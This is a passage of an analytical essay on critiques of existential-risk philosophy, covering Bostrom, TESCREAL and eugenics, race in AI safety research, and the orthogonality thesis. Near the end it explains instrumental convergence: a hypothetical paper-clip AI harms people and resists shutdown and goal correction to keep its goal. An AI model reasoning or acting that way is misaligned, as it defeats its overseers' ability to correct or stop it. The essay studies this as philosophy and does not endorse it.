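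The argument is more convincing about dependence than about death. Suppose a superintelligence looked after people so well that nobody needed anyone else's help, and made every important decision better than they could. They might live for a very long time in perfect comfort and find that nothing they did made any difference to anybody. This would be a loss even if no one suffered, and counting lives would not reveal it. Judging how good those lives were could reveal it, but only if the judge already thought that being needed was part of a good life.

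### Superintelligence as the goal and the threat

Woods told The Good Robot that in existential-risk thinking superintelligence is "both the goal and the problem". People who think this way fear most that a superintelligence will kill everyone, yet their greatest hope is to become superintelligent or to have a superintelligence that solves every other problem. Woods and Schuster find this ironic.

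Bostrom can fear intelligence and depend on it without contradiction, but his fear counts against the claim that he values intelligence for its own sake. In his best-known example, a machine whose only task is to make paper clips turns the whole Earth, people included, into raw material. Schuster and Woods call this a capitalist fever dream and ask who would program such a machine. But Bostrom presents it as a disaster, even though the machine is more intelligent than any human who ever lived. He would have little reason to object to this outcome if intelligence were what he wanted to preserve.

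Schuster adds artistic and social intelligence to the other kinds that he and Woods want to recognise, and he asks why a superintelligence shouldn't be one that cares for the planet and for others "from the get go". But within each kind, it is possible to have the skill without the concern. A confidence trickster may be extremely good at reading other people's feelings. If "emotional intelligence" means the skill, a machine could have more of it than anyone and still be dangerous. If it means caring about people, then Schuster is using the term for good values, which Bostrom would ask for too.

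Woods also argues that intelligence can't be separated from the body. He draws on the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles and a long line of feminist writing about embodiment, and he suspects that the wish to escape the body is a modern version of the Christian belief in an immortal soul. His claim is hard to defend if it is about ability, because AI systems without bodies already do much difficult intellectual work. It is much more plausible if it is about the capacity to care. It is an open question whether anything could matter to a mind that never gets hungry and has nobody to lose, and Bostrom's largest totals depend on the answer.

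### Jonas and the duty to keep duties possible

Schuster and Woods want to prevent human extinction, and they draw their reason from Hans Jonas, a Jewish philosopher who studied with Heidegger. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas argued that earlier moral philosophers had taken the human condition as fixed and assumed that people could do only limited harm. Nuclear weapons, environmental destruction and genetic engineering made both assumptions false. Evolution had produced beings who could take responsibility for others, and Jonas thought that their duties now included making sure that such beings continued to exist. Schuster and Woods state this duty as "humans ought to maintain the ability to have oughts".

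Jonas's rule was "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." Bostrom could agree with it, but Jonas reached it without adding up lives, and he thought the duty went no further. He held that people owe their descendants a world fit to live in, but not perfection, immortality or an end to work and suffering. He distrusted what he called the "utopian" drift of technology, which carries people towards such goals whether or not they have chosen them. He would not have considered it a failure if a planet supported a few billion mortal people for as long as it could.

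But the capacity for responsibility is an ability, so Colebrook's objection to making an ability the thing that must survive also applies to Jonas. The imaginary infection that left everyone alive and content but severely disabled would destroy responsibility as thoroughly as science. Responsibility is more attractive to preserve than intelligence because it is directed at others, but a newborn has neither.

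Schuster and Woods also quote Jonas's remark that "Only for the changeable and the perishable can one be responsible." They take it as a warning against trying to make people perfect. But the remark only restricts whom one can be responsible for. A nearly indestructible being could be responsible for fragile ones, so the remark doesn't show that a responsible being must itself be fragile.

Jonas wanted a habitable world "through all future time", but Schuster and Woods think political plans should cover some intermediate period, such as the hundred thousand years in Michael Madsen's film *Into Eternity*, about the storage of nuclear waste. They do take from Jonas a ban on permanently deciding what sort of existence later generations may have. They allow that some kinds of superintelligence might even expand the conditions for care, so they chiefly oppose the irreversible step. Bostrom also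 fears irreversible steps, but he thinks permanently ruling out a change in human nature could be one of them.

### Brassier's question

The philosopher Ray Brassier challenges those who defend the human condition as it is, asking what "exactly is reasonable about accepting birth, suffering, and death as ineluctable facts." He writes from the political left and wants people to use reason and technology to remake themselves for the sake of a more just world. He calls this Prometheanism, after the Titan who stole fire for humankind. He says its critics assume a "fragile equilibrium" between what people are given and what they make, and he sees no reason to believe it exists. In *Nihil Unbound* he also denies that death gives life its meaning. The sun will burn out and matter itself will eventually disintegrate, which he takes as evidence that the universe has no purpose.

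Schuster and Woods concede that there is no natural balance for anyone to upset, but they argue that this doesn't mean people should be able to revise everything. They add that if the universe has no purposes, it doesn't require anyone to pursue reason to the limit either. They also warn that technologies powerful enough to remake human beings might escape collective control and leave nobody able to correct a mistake. In their view, people must not use their freedom to revise the human condition in a way that ends that freedom.

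The first answer justifies letting people stay as they are, but not stopping someone with a painful hereditary disease from changing. The warning about control is much stronger, but it is an argument about safety, and it would lose its force if the change were reversible and freely chosen. Neither answer gives a reason to think suffering or death is good for anyone. Schuster and Woods credit technology, along with practices of care, with making recent catastrophes survivable, so they already accept some interference with what is given. They would need to explain what separates a vaccine from "de-existentializing". Their best option is probably to distinguish helping people to live from arranging matters so that nothing depends on them any longer, a distinction that has little to do with how long people live.

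### Hecker: the future as a technical problem

Hecker's Cambridge doctoral thesis in politics, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018), applies Heidegger's later philosophy to the study of existential risk. Heidegger held that modern technology is more fundamentally a way of seeing things than a collection of tools. Once there is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine, people see the river as a supply of power. He called things seen this way "standing reserve", or stock kept ready for use, and he feared that people would come to see themselves as stock too. Anyone who thinks of technology only as a neutral tool will miss this danger and will respond to every problem technology causes by looking for better technology.

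Hecker finds this response in existential-risk research. Bostrom recommends slowing down inventions that raise existential risk and speeding up those that protect against it, so his remedy for dangerous technology is to develop technology in the right order. The physicist David Deutsch, another of Hecker's examples, points out that people must once have frozen to death on top of the means of making a fire, and that cholera victims died within sight of hearths that could have boiled their water. He concludes that even a natural disaster is really a disaster of ignorance. For Hecker, this way of thinking turns the future of humanity into a "technological optimisation problem", with politics and ethics in a supporting role.

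Heidegger can be read as tracing the urge for mastery to a rage against the world as it is, but Hecker acknowledges that existential-risk researchers can come to it from a wish to survive, because without technology some natural catastrophe will eventually kill everyone. Heidegger said almost nothing about survival. He treated the atomic bomb as essentially the same thing as mechanised farming, and regarded even thinking about the future in terms of catastrophe as technological behaviour. Hecker therefore turns to two of Heidegger's students, Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders, who kept much of his criticism of technology but thought that people could and should act against the bomb. Anders was furious that, in an age of death camps and nuclear weapons, his teacher's great concern was the forgetting of "being".

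The thesis ends with a paradox. Existential-risk researchers want to save humanity, but they think of everything, including humanity, as a process open to redesign. Hecker argues that once anything about human beings is negotiable, the researchers can no longer say what they are trying to save, and technological development takes the place of the missing value. Hecker anticipates the reply that, in the short term, they are obviously trying to save the people alive now and their children. For Heidegger and his students, Hecker says, this reply is a red herring, because it puts off the question of what humanity is until engineers are ready to change it.

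The reply deserves to be taken more seriously. An epidemiologist can work to stop a pandemic without a theory of what human beings might become, just as a doctor can treat a patient without a definition of personhood. Bostrom also has a standard of value that he doesn't derive from technology. He assumes that people's lives usually have positive value, though a critic may think this a poor standard.

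Hecker is more convincing about the place of technology in Bostrom's scheme. Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes and defines each by whether humanity reaches technological maturity and what happens if it does. But Hecker goes too far in saying that "existential catastrophe" and "end of technological development" have become synonyms, because in one of the four classes, "flawed realization", humanity reaches technological maturity and the result is still dismal. Bostrom must therefore want something from technology besides the technology itself.

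## The charge that prized intelligence carries racial and eugenic rankings

Schuster and Woods complain that the human being in Heidegger's philosophy has no sex, race or parents. Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican novelist and theorist, thinks the human being in most modern Western thought does have a sex and a race, and that Western thinkers seldom notice. In a 2003 essay, she argues that they took one kind of person, whom she calls "Man", to represent all human beings, and measured other people by how far they fell short of him. Man is white, male, comfortably off and, above all, rational.

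In Wynter's view, every society has a "descriptive statement" of the human, a shared and mostly unspoken answer to what a person is. Medieval Christians gave a religious answer, which set the redeemed apart from the fallen. When educated Europeans stopped relying on it, they still defined themselves by contrast, now with "subhuman" people who supposedly lacked reason, and they used this contrast to justify slavery and colonial rule. After Darwin, the contrast became a biological one between people evolution had selected and people it had rejected.

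Wynter calls the mistake "overrepresentation", and people can make it without meaning to exclude anybody. For example, a company might test a new drug only on men and then print a single dose for "adults" on the packet. The company has let men stand for all adults, even though it doesn't deny that women are adults, and the dose may harm women who take it.

Bostrom's definition of humanity covers every human society, so a critic can't fairly accuse him of leaving any people out. Wynter's criticism would apply instead to Bostrom's appeal to what "we" have reason to value, since "we" may in practice mean a small circle of academics. That is only a suspicion unless a critic can show either that the ideal of intelligence came with a ranking of peoples, or that researchers leave out some people's interests when they set priorities.

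Wynter objects to using one group's idea of reason to decide who is rational. She does not oppose thinking or saving humanity, and Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, quote her hope for "the full cognitive and behavioral autonomy of the human species itself/ourselves". Colebrook's objection is different, as she rejects any ranking of lives by ability.

### Eugenics and the fear of extinction

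Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving humanity by influencing who has children. *Elites Against Extinction* (Harper, 2021) shows that his British followers often presented it as a way to save the species. The physician Caleb Saleeby announced in 1909 that eugenics would save the world. In 1923 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a future in which growing babies outside the womb had saved civilisation from collapsing through "the greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population". In 1928 the doctor Charles Bond compared the feeble poor to cancer cells and said that people should welcome the extinction of "the degenerate race". The biologist Julian Huxley warned in 1936 that humanity would gradually destroy itself unless it adopted eugenics.

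These writers held different views on race. Haldane was a firm anti-imperialist who died an Indian citizen, and Huxley campaigned against the Nazi programme. According to Harper, racial nativism was strongest in the American movement, and several of the British writers he quotes were thinking mainly of the poor. But they all believed that the future of civilisation depended on the better sort of people having enough children.

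Huxley connects the history of eugenics to Bostrom's work on existential risk. His 1957 essay popularized the word "transhumanism". Kellis (2025), in *Existential Health Care Ethics*, argues that Huxley recast eugenics after the war by joining it to the new language of human rights, and traces the transhumanist movement to the secular religion he proposed. Bostrom was a transhumanist when he defined existential risk in 2002, and he was partly concerned with protecting the chance of a posthuman future.

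The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made this line of descent a general thesis. Gebru is known for her research on racial bias in face-analysis software, and she founded the research institute DAIR. She and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for a web magazine, according to the magazine's publisher at the Truthdig event *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want people to settle space and become new kinds of mind. Singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence fairly soon. "Rationalism" here means a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that studies how to reason and decide better.

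Gebru and Torres published their argument in a 2024 paper. The first eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling reproduction, and came to treat intelligence as a hereditary quantity that an IQ test could measure. A second wave, in the late twentieth century, hoped to reach a similar goal through genetic engineering and other technology. Transhumanism belongs to this wave, and Gebru and Torres think the other movements in the TESCREAL acronym overlap with it in ideas and membership. They argue that most supporters of these movements dream of a superintelligence more rational than any human, and still rely on the eugenicists' conception of IQ. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents the paper as an explanation of why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do.

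According to Silva and Oduro, Gebru and Torres see the movements as pairing utopia with apocalypse, because a technology powerful enough to create a paradise could also destroy humanity. Fear of this existential risk then becomes a reason to build the technology before somebody less careful does. Torres, who defended longtermism until about 2019, explains in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* that the acronym captures the range of overlapping ideas better than "longtermism" does.

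The historical connection through Huxley is solid. But people can inherit their predecessors' hope of improving humans without also inheriting their view of which humans are inferior. Whether existential-risk researchers inherited both has to be judged from what they have written, and two texts by Bostrom are the obvious places to look.

### "Dysgenic" pressures

Eugenicists feared that civilisation was interfering with natural selection and so damaging the human gene pool. They called such effects "dysgenic". Bostrom used the word, in quotation marks, as the heading of a short entry in his 2002 paper, where he listed it among the possible causes of a "crunch", his term for a class of futures without posthumanity.

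He suggests that an advanced society may need a large enough share of "intellectually talented individuals". In some places, he says, people with greater intellectual achievements seem to have fewer children. If that continued long enough, humans might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species", which he calls *homo philoprogenitus* (lover of many offspring). He doesn't mention race or propose that anyone have more or fewer children.

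He then gives reasons not to worry. IQ scores rose dramatically during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect, although he adds that nobody has settled whether important abilities rose with them. He also expects that parents will soon be able to choose genes that correlate with intellectual capacity, health and long life. Natural evolution, he argues, is so slow that other developments will overtake it. As a rough illustration, if selection lowered the average score by one point in a thirty-year generation, the Flynn effect, usually estimated at about three points a decade, would raise it by about nine points in the same time.

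Bostrom also considers crunches as a class much less likely than sudden extinction, and says that they should not dominate anyone's thinking. But he says he tried to list the risks in each class roughly in order of probability, and he puts dysgenic pressures third out of five, ahead of the possibility that the technology for becoming posthuman is too difficult. That ranking is hard to explain if evolution is far too slow to matter.

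The entry doesn't rank races, but it resembles the older arguments. Haldane and Bostrom both describe a civilisation that depends on one group of people while another group has more children. "Talented" is a gentler word than "desirable", and Bostrom thinks the danger is remote, but he can think that without questioning the assumptions behind it. The scenario works only if differences in intellectual achievement are significantly genetic. Selection can't act on differences that come from schooling or money, and Bostrom doesn't discuss how much of the pattern he mentions has such causes.

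Nothing else in the paper depends on the entry. Bostrom's case for preventing extinction is based on how many people might live, not on how intelligent they would be.

### The email of 1996

Six years before that paper, as a student in his early twenties, Bostrom wrote to the Extropians' mailing list during a discussion about blunt speech. His example of a blunt sentence that he liked and thought true was that Black people are more stupid than white people. He added that most people would hear this as a statement of hatred, which he wrote out using a racial slur. He also wrote that he did not dislike Black people or think it fair to treat them badly.

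Bostrom published the email himself in January 2023, with an apology, after hearing that somebody was searching the list's archives. He called the email disgusting, repudiated it and said that it had not represented his views even when he wrote it. He said that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care is deeply unfair and sometimes leads to differences in cognitive capacity. He also said that whether genes contribute to differences between groups was not his area of expertise, and that he would leave the question to others.

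The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of that movement's main organisations, condemned Bostrom's words within days and said that all people count equally. Many readers thought his apology made matters worse because he took back the language but left the factual claim open. Others replied that a philosopher may decline to take a position on a question outside his field. On 23 January Truthdig published an essay on Bostrom and the "eternal return of eugenics", in which Torres traced part of the appeal of longtermism to scientific racism. Oxford University investigated and, according to Bostrom, told him that August that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

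The email shows that one of the field's founders, as a young man, believed in a racial ranking of intelligence and said so on a forum of one of the movements in Gebru and Torres's acronym. It doesn't show that he thought some races mattered less, and he denied wanting anyone treated badly. The belief was still a poor inference. Average test scores differ between groups in some countries, but the cause can't be determined from the scores, and there is no good evidence that genes explain the gaps between racial groups. The Flynn effect, which Bostrom himself cited in 2002, is a reason for doubt, because average scores have changed a lot within a few decades, while a population's genes hardly change in that time.

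The email illustrates a habit of mind, though one man's email can't establish what a whole field values. People with this habit treat IQ as a plain measurement of something very important and take pride in stating the results regardless of who is listening. They can come to accept a racial ranking while believing that they are only being objective, which is close to what Wynter means by mistaking one group's standard for the standard.

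### Ancestry, consent and a disputed label

Defenders reply that an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true, and that assuming they do is the genetic fallacy. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* gives the example of the liberal political philosopher John Rawls, who supported a form of eugenics. Nobody concludes from this that his whole theory of justice is false. Statistics is an even clearer case. Galton introduced the modern idea of correlation. Ronald Fisher, who wrote in 1926 about eugenics as a cure for the decay of civilisations, invented many of the methods that scientists, including those who study racism, use every day.

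The reply succeeds against anyone who treats the genealogy as a refutation, but Harper does not treat it that way. He says that existential-risk researchers are not villains, and he calls it "rather hyperbolic" of Torres to have written that Bostrom's philosophy has all the ingredients of a genocidal catastrophe. He complains instead that the researchers ignore their own history. In his review of *X-Risk*, a history of the idea of human extinction by Thomas Moynihan, who worked with Bostrom's institute, Harper found that the book mentions Haldane but never uses the word "eugenics" in its 424 pages.

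History can help show where an inherited prejudice might remain. Earlier writers used words such as "talent" and "enhancement" to rank people, which is a good reason to look closely when somebody uses them now. This history gives no reason to doubt that an asteroid impact would be terrible. Defenders can also trace the origins of the critics' ideas. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's language about utopia and apocalypse to Christian theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. If descent were enough to discredit a view, this would count against the critics too.

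Another reply, in *Most people endorse some form of eugenics*, also on the forum, distinguishes coercive eugenics, which violates people's freedom to choose partners and have children, from a "libertarian" kind that relies on persuasion and education. Bostrom's 2002 remedy was voluntary, since it left the choice of genes to parents. The difference matters greatly to the people involved, because twentieth-century governments sterilised people against their will, while a clinic that offers parents a test does not force anyone.

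But a choice can be voluntary and still rank some people above others. In a country where employers prefer light skin, many parents might choose lighter skin for their children if a clinic offered it, to spare them some unfair treatment. Nobody would have forced them, yet within a few generations their choices would have changed the population's skin colour to fit the employers' prejudice. Parents who select for high IQ scores might be acting on a better ideal or on a similar prejudice, and the fact that they chose freely doesn't show which.

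The stakes in existential-risk arguments also make it harder to defend consent. Others have little reason to interfere with parents' choices that affect only their own families. But if civilisation may depend on having enough talented people, as Bostrom thought possible, a couple who refuse enhancement take a small risk with everyone's future. Bostrom avoids this conclusion because he thinks evolution is too slow for the danger to be real. Someone who thought the danger urgent would need a separate principle to protect the couple's choice.

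The dispute over the acronym is mostly about whether its seven movements belong together. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, contrasts Yudkowsky with the investor Marc Andreessen, both of whom Gebru and Torres place in the bundle. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths. *Against TESCREALISM* adds the example of Brian Tomasik, an effective altruist who mainly wants to prevent extreme suffering and who opposes both space settlement and digital minds. The post also compares the acronym to "Demotism", a made-up category that groups democracy with fascism and communism so that their crimes count against democracy.

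People within the TESCREAL bundle also disagree about eugenics. James Hughes, a transhumanist, directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which published *The Specter of Eugenics*. *The Specter of Eugenics* attacks IQ tests as a way of justifying inequality and notes that transhumanism bears a "striking similarity" to eugenics. Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, answered Gebru and Torres in an essay whose title includes the phrases "conspiracy theories", "left futurism" and "the attack on TESCREAL". In *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Bungacast, they discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what might replace it. People on the left who want technology to change human life for everyone's benefit do not fit easily into a lineage of elites protecting their own kind.

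Brennan admits that the label is useful to outsiders because Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that most people would find strange. Both think that human minds are not special or unique, that the future will become very odd very quickly, that AI is among the most important technologies shaping it, and that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares the outsider to a medieval peasant, who would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common.

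None of those four assumptions ranks one human being above another. Someone could hold all of them and still think IQ tests are worthless, so the common ground Brennan finds doesn't show that a eugenic ranking in one ideology in the bundle is shared by the rest. Critics have to make the charge against particular people and cite particular texts. Globaia acknowledges part of this in its summary of the paper, warning that people associated with the seven ideologies don't all hold every view, and that the paper's claim concerns the ideologies driving the race to build artificial general intelligence.

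### Race in research on AI safety

Silva and Oduro look for Wynter's "Man" in current research. They argue that the scope of AI safety decides "whose well-being stands for all of humanity", and they stated beforehand which results would contradict them. They analysed 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into ethics, safety, reliability, and everything else. A second model from the same family checked the 8,374 candidates for ethics and safety again, discarded those that dealt with either topic only in passing, and recorded what the rest mentioned about harm and race. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

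Of the 2,182 safety abstracts, eight mention race, six of them only when describing a dataset. Of the other two, one presents a method for examining image generators, which the researchers applied to bias, and one presents an argument about controlling advanced AI that draws on Indigenous thought. None mentions Black people or the African diaspora. Among the ethics papers, 442 mention race, or about one in ten, and 77 mention Black communities. At that rate, about 40 safety papers would have mentioned them. Harm to people or social groups is mentioned in 11% of the safety abstracts, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts.

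Silva and Oduro count work on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem in the most advanced models. They acknowledge that this makes the separation of race from safety "partly true by construction", and offer three measures that they think avoid the problem. One is how often safety papers mention race, but that surely depends on which papers they classify as safety. Another team had used a broader definition of safety at overlapping conferences, and Silva and Oduro's first screening classified only 27% of that team's safety papers as safety.

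Their other two measures are more reliable. They found 254 papers in which race was a central or substantial topic, and only 3 of these described the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers. In the most revealing cases, the safety measures themselves did the harm. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models behave well, worked badly for speakers of African American English. A filter that silences people because of their dialect has failed as a safety measure, but the papers present this as a matter of ethics.

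The labels seem fairly reliable. A model from a different company gave the same result as the first screening for 98% of papers, after weighting. One of the two researchers also checked 131 labels on which the models differed, and agreed with the study's label on 96 of them. The study missed some papers that named Black communities, so the true number is probably a little higher than 77.

In an abstract, researchers tell colleagues in a few sentences what is new in their work. A large collection of abstracts can show which topics a field puts forward and which kinds of evidence it rewards, but not why. An engineer who studies the inner workings of a language model may care a great deal about racism and have no reason to mention it in 200 words. Abstracts also don't record what researchers discuss later in a paper.

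The same data give a reason not to infer researchers' values directly from their topics. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about biological weapons, tests for dangerous capabilities, models that scheme, or methods of controlling them. If silence about race proved that safety researchers don't value Black lives, near-silence about these dangers would prove that they hardly value human survival, their supposed obsession. Silva and Oduro call the low figure surprising. A simpler explanation for both is that machine learning conferences reward technical results about models. That doesn't excuse the neglect, but it makes worship of intelligence a less likely cause. Most of these researchers are also engineers, and they may never have read Bostrom.

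Company policies are better evidence about priorities, because companies write them to decide which harms require action. Most leading AI developers have published frameworks that set thresholds at which they must add safeguards or stop. According to Silva and Oduro, the frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most contain no threshold for racial discrimination. The two exceptions they found are the chip company Nvidia, whose framework covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and the AI company Cohere, whose framework covers discriminatory results in ordinary use. A company could reply that discrimination law already applies to its products, but somebody still had to choose which harms would trigger action. Wynter's question about whose harm stands for everyone's applies to that choice.

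### Whether warnings about extinction distract from present harms

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told *Rolling Stone* in 2023 that he considered the possible replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. He was comparing the size of two dangers, which doesn't imply that the victims of discrimination count for less. But critics fear that if influential people keep making this comparison, the smaller danger will get no attention. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on global AI governance, accepts that existential risks deserve some attention but questions wealthy countries' habit of treating them as the most important when people in poorer countries already suffer from other harms.

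Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set this argument out in steps. Talk of extinction supposedly distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, helping companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. They find no evidence that such talk increases hype and investment. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about extinction. They add that more investment could also pay for work on present problems.

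Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks. The headlines about extinction raised people's estimates of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

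If such headlines distract people, they should also lower concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The table shows the change in concern ratings for these harms compared with the control group.

| Rating of AI's present harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | not measured | not measured | +0.14 |
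| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, an increase, remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger June experiment. People in the June experiment also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

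*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". That goes further than the experiments, which show that reading five headlines doesn't make members of the public care less about bias. Critics are at least as worried about ministers, funders and company boards, who have limited budgets and meeting time and could neglect a problem while sincerely saying in a survey that it matters.

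In Silva and Oduro's counts of papers accepted at ten conferences, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213, and stayed between 5% and 7% of all accepted papers, although by 2025 their share had fallen to 4.2% at the conferences on machine learning and language. Ethics papers about race rose from 17 to 69, and their share of all papers rose slightly, from 0.24% to 0.34%. The counts suggest that research on racial harm did not shrink as safety research expanded, but they can't show whether it would have grown faster if safety had attracted less money and talent.

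## The defence: intelligence as a condition of value, not the value itself

Five years before Colebrook accused him of wanting to preserve an ability, Bostrom denied that intelligence is enough for a good future. In his 2013 paper, he considers whether another intelligent species might evolve if humans died out. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years or so, so there is plenty of time, but he thinks a successor is far from certain, and even less likely if the disaster also killed the great apes. Even if one evolved, it might lack the qualities that we have reason to value. Intelligence, he writes, "may be necessary" for a desirable future, "but it is not sufficient". Someone who valued only intelligence wouldn't reason this way, because if the new species could do physics, the main loss would be the time it took to evolve.

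Bostrom doesn't specify whether "necessary" here means necessary as a means or as a part. A match is a means of lighting a candle and isn't needed once the candle is burning, while notes are necessary for a melody because it consists of them. For a utilitarian, intelligence is a means. It helps people to grow food and cure diseases, and if they could be just as happy without it, they would have lost nothing. For someone who thinks that knowledge makes life worth living, intelligence is more like a part of what is valuable, since nobody can know why a theorem is true without understanding the proof. The claim that intelligence is only a condition of value therefore fits the second view less well than it fits utilitarianism.

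Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom finds value in many things other than intelligence. His main calculation assumes that people's lives usually have positive value, which depends on how good and how long they are. He also gives reasons for preventing an existential catastrophe that don't involve adding up lives. A catastrophe would frustrate many strong preferences, and most people would probably want to prevent one if they thought it over. We may owe it to our ancestors to pass on what they left us. A religious believer might expect God to be displeased if people destroyed his masterpiece. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that we may have duties to wild animals. He says a civilisation with mature technology that never relieved their suffering could count as a "flawed realization", so even a highly intelligent civilisation could fall into one of his four classes of existential catastrophe.

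A critic might still object that Bostrom's assumption is about "the lives of persons" and that he doesn't define "persons". If he means beings who can reason, he has made intelligence a requirement for a life to count after all. The footnote about animals suggests that he doesn't mean this, although he only says "might".

In the paper, the most important use of intelligence is to find out what is valuable. Bostrom thinks that our present ideas about value may be badly confused. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked wonderful and turned out to be dismal. He therefore wants people to gain far more intelligence, knowledge and sound judgement, so that they can foresee what each possible future would be like and understand what it would mean for human values. He also wants them to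 cooperate better and develop more powerful technology, without corrupting their values in the process. He warns that more of any one of these capacities is not always an improvement, because a civilisation that acquires some technologies before it has enough insight and coordination may destroy itself.

This is a strong argument because it doesn't depend on any particular theory of value. A utilitarian, a Kantian and a Buddhist who admit they could be wrong all have a reason to want somebody around who can discover the mistake. The argument does assume that more intelligent people will be better at discovering such mistakes. Kittay would probably disagree, because she thinks some moral convictions are more trustworthy than any clever argument against them.

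### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom had already explained why intelligence isn't sufficient for value. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and "means-ends reasoning in general", and this skill can serve any end. An artificial mind might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever.

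Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which minds are possible. It doesn't imply that anyone knows how to give a machine decent goals, and he thinks it would be easier to build a machine that counts sand than one with human values.

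Bostrom's paper-clip machine shows how intelligence can make a bad goal more dangerous. The machine has a reason to harm people even though it doesn't hate them, because their bodies contain matter it could use and they might switch it off, in which case it would make fewer clips. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from giving it a better goal, because a future version of itself that cared about people would make fewer clips too. Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent's final goal is, the agent will usually achieve it better if it survives and keeps that goal. A more intelligent machine is more likely to notice these reasons and to act on them successfully.

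Bostrom has several replies to the natural objection that a truly intelligent being would realise that paper clips aren't worth all this. The first draws on David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, who thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. On Hume's view, the machine could believe that killing people is wrong and not care. But Bostrom doesn't think the thesis depends on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, the machine might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might even be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire.

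Bostrom also borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be brilliant at getting what he prefers. Likewise, Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that any fully rational being would grasp and obey, but a superb planner might lack some faculty needed to grasp them.

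These replies work partly because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly. Someone who thinks an intelligent person must be able to tell what is worth doing will feel that he has left out the most interesting part, but this dispute is mostly about what the word means. Both sides can agree that skill at planning doesn't guarantee good aims, and that a machine with only that skill could still kill everyone. History gives some support to the first point. Shirō Ishii, an able microbiologist, used his training to run Japan's wartime experiments on prisoners.

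If intelligence always brought good values with it, preserving intelligence would reliably preserve everything else worth having, and it would hardly matter which of them one cared about. The thesis implies that it may not, so anyone who wants a good future has to say what else that future should contain. This doesn't prove that intelligence has no final value. A person could accept the whole thesis and still admire a galaxy of paper clips because a supreme intellect had planned it.

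Bostrom is closer here to Schuster and Woods than either side might expect. They object that weighing and calculating can't explain why anything matters. His orthogonality thesis similarly implies that no amount of skill in choosing means will supply an end worth having.

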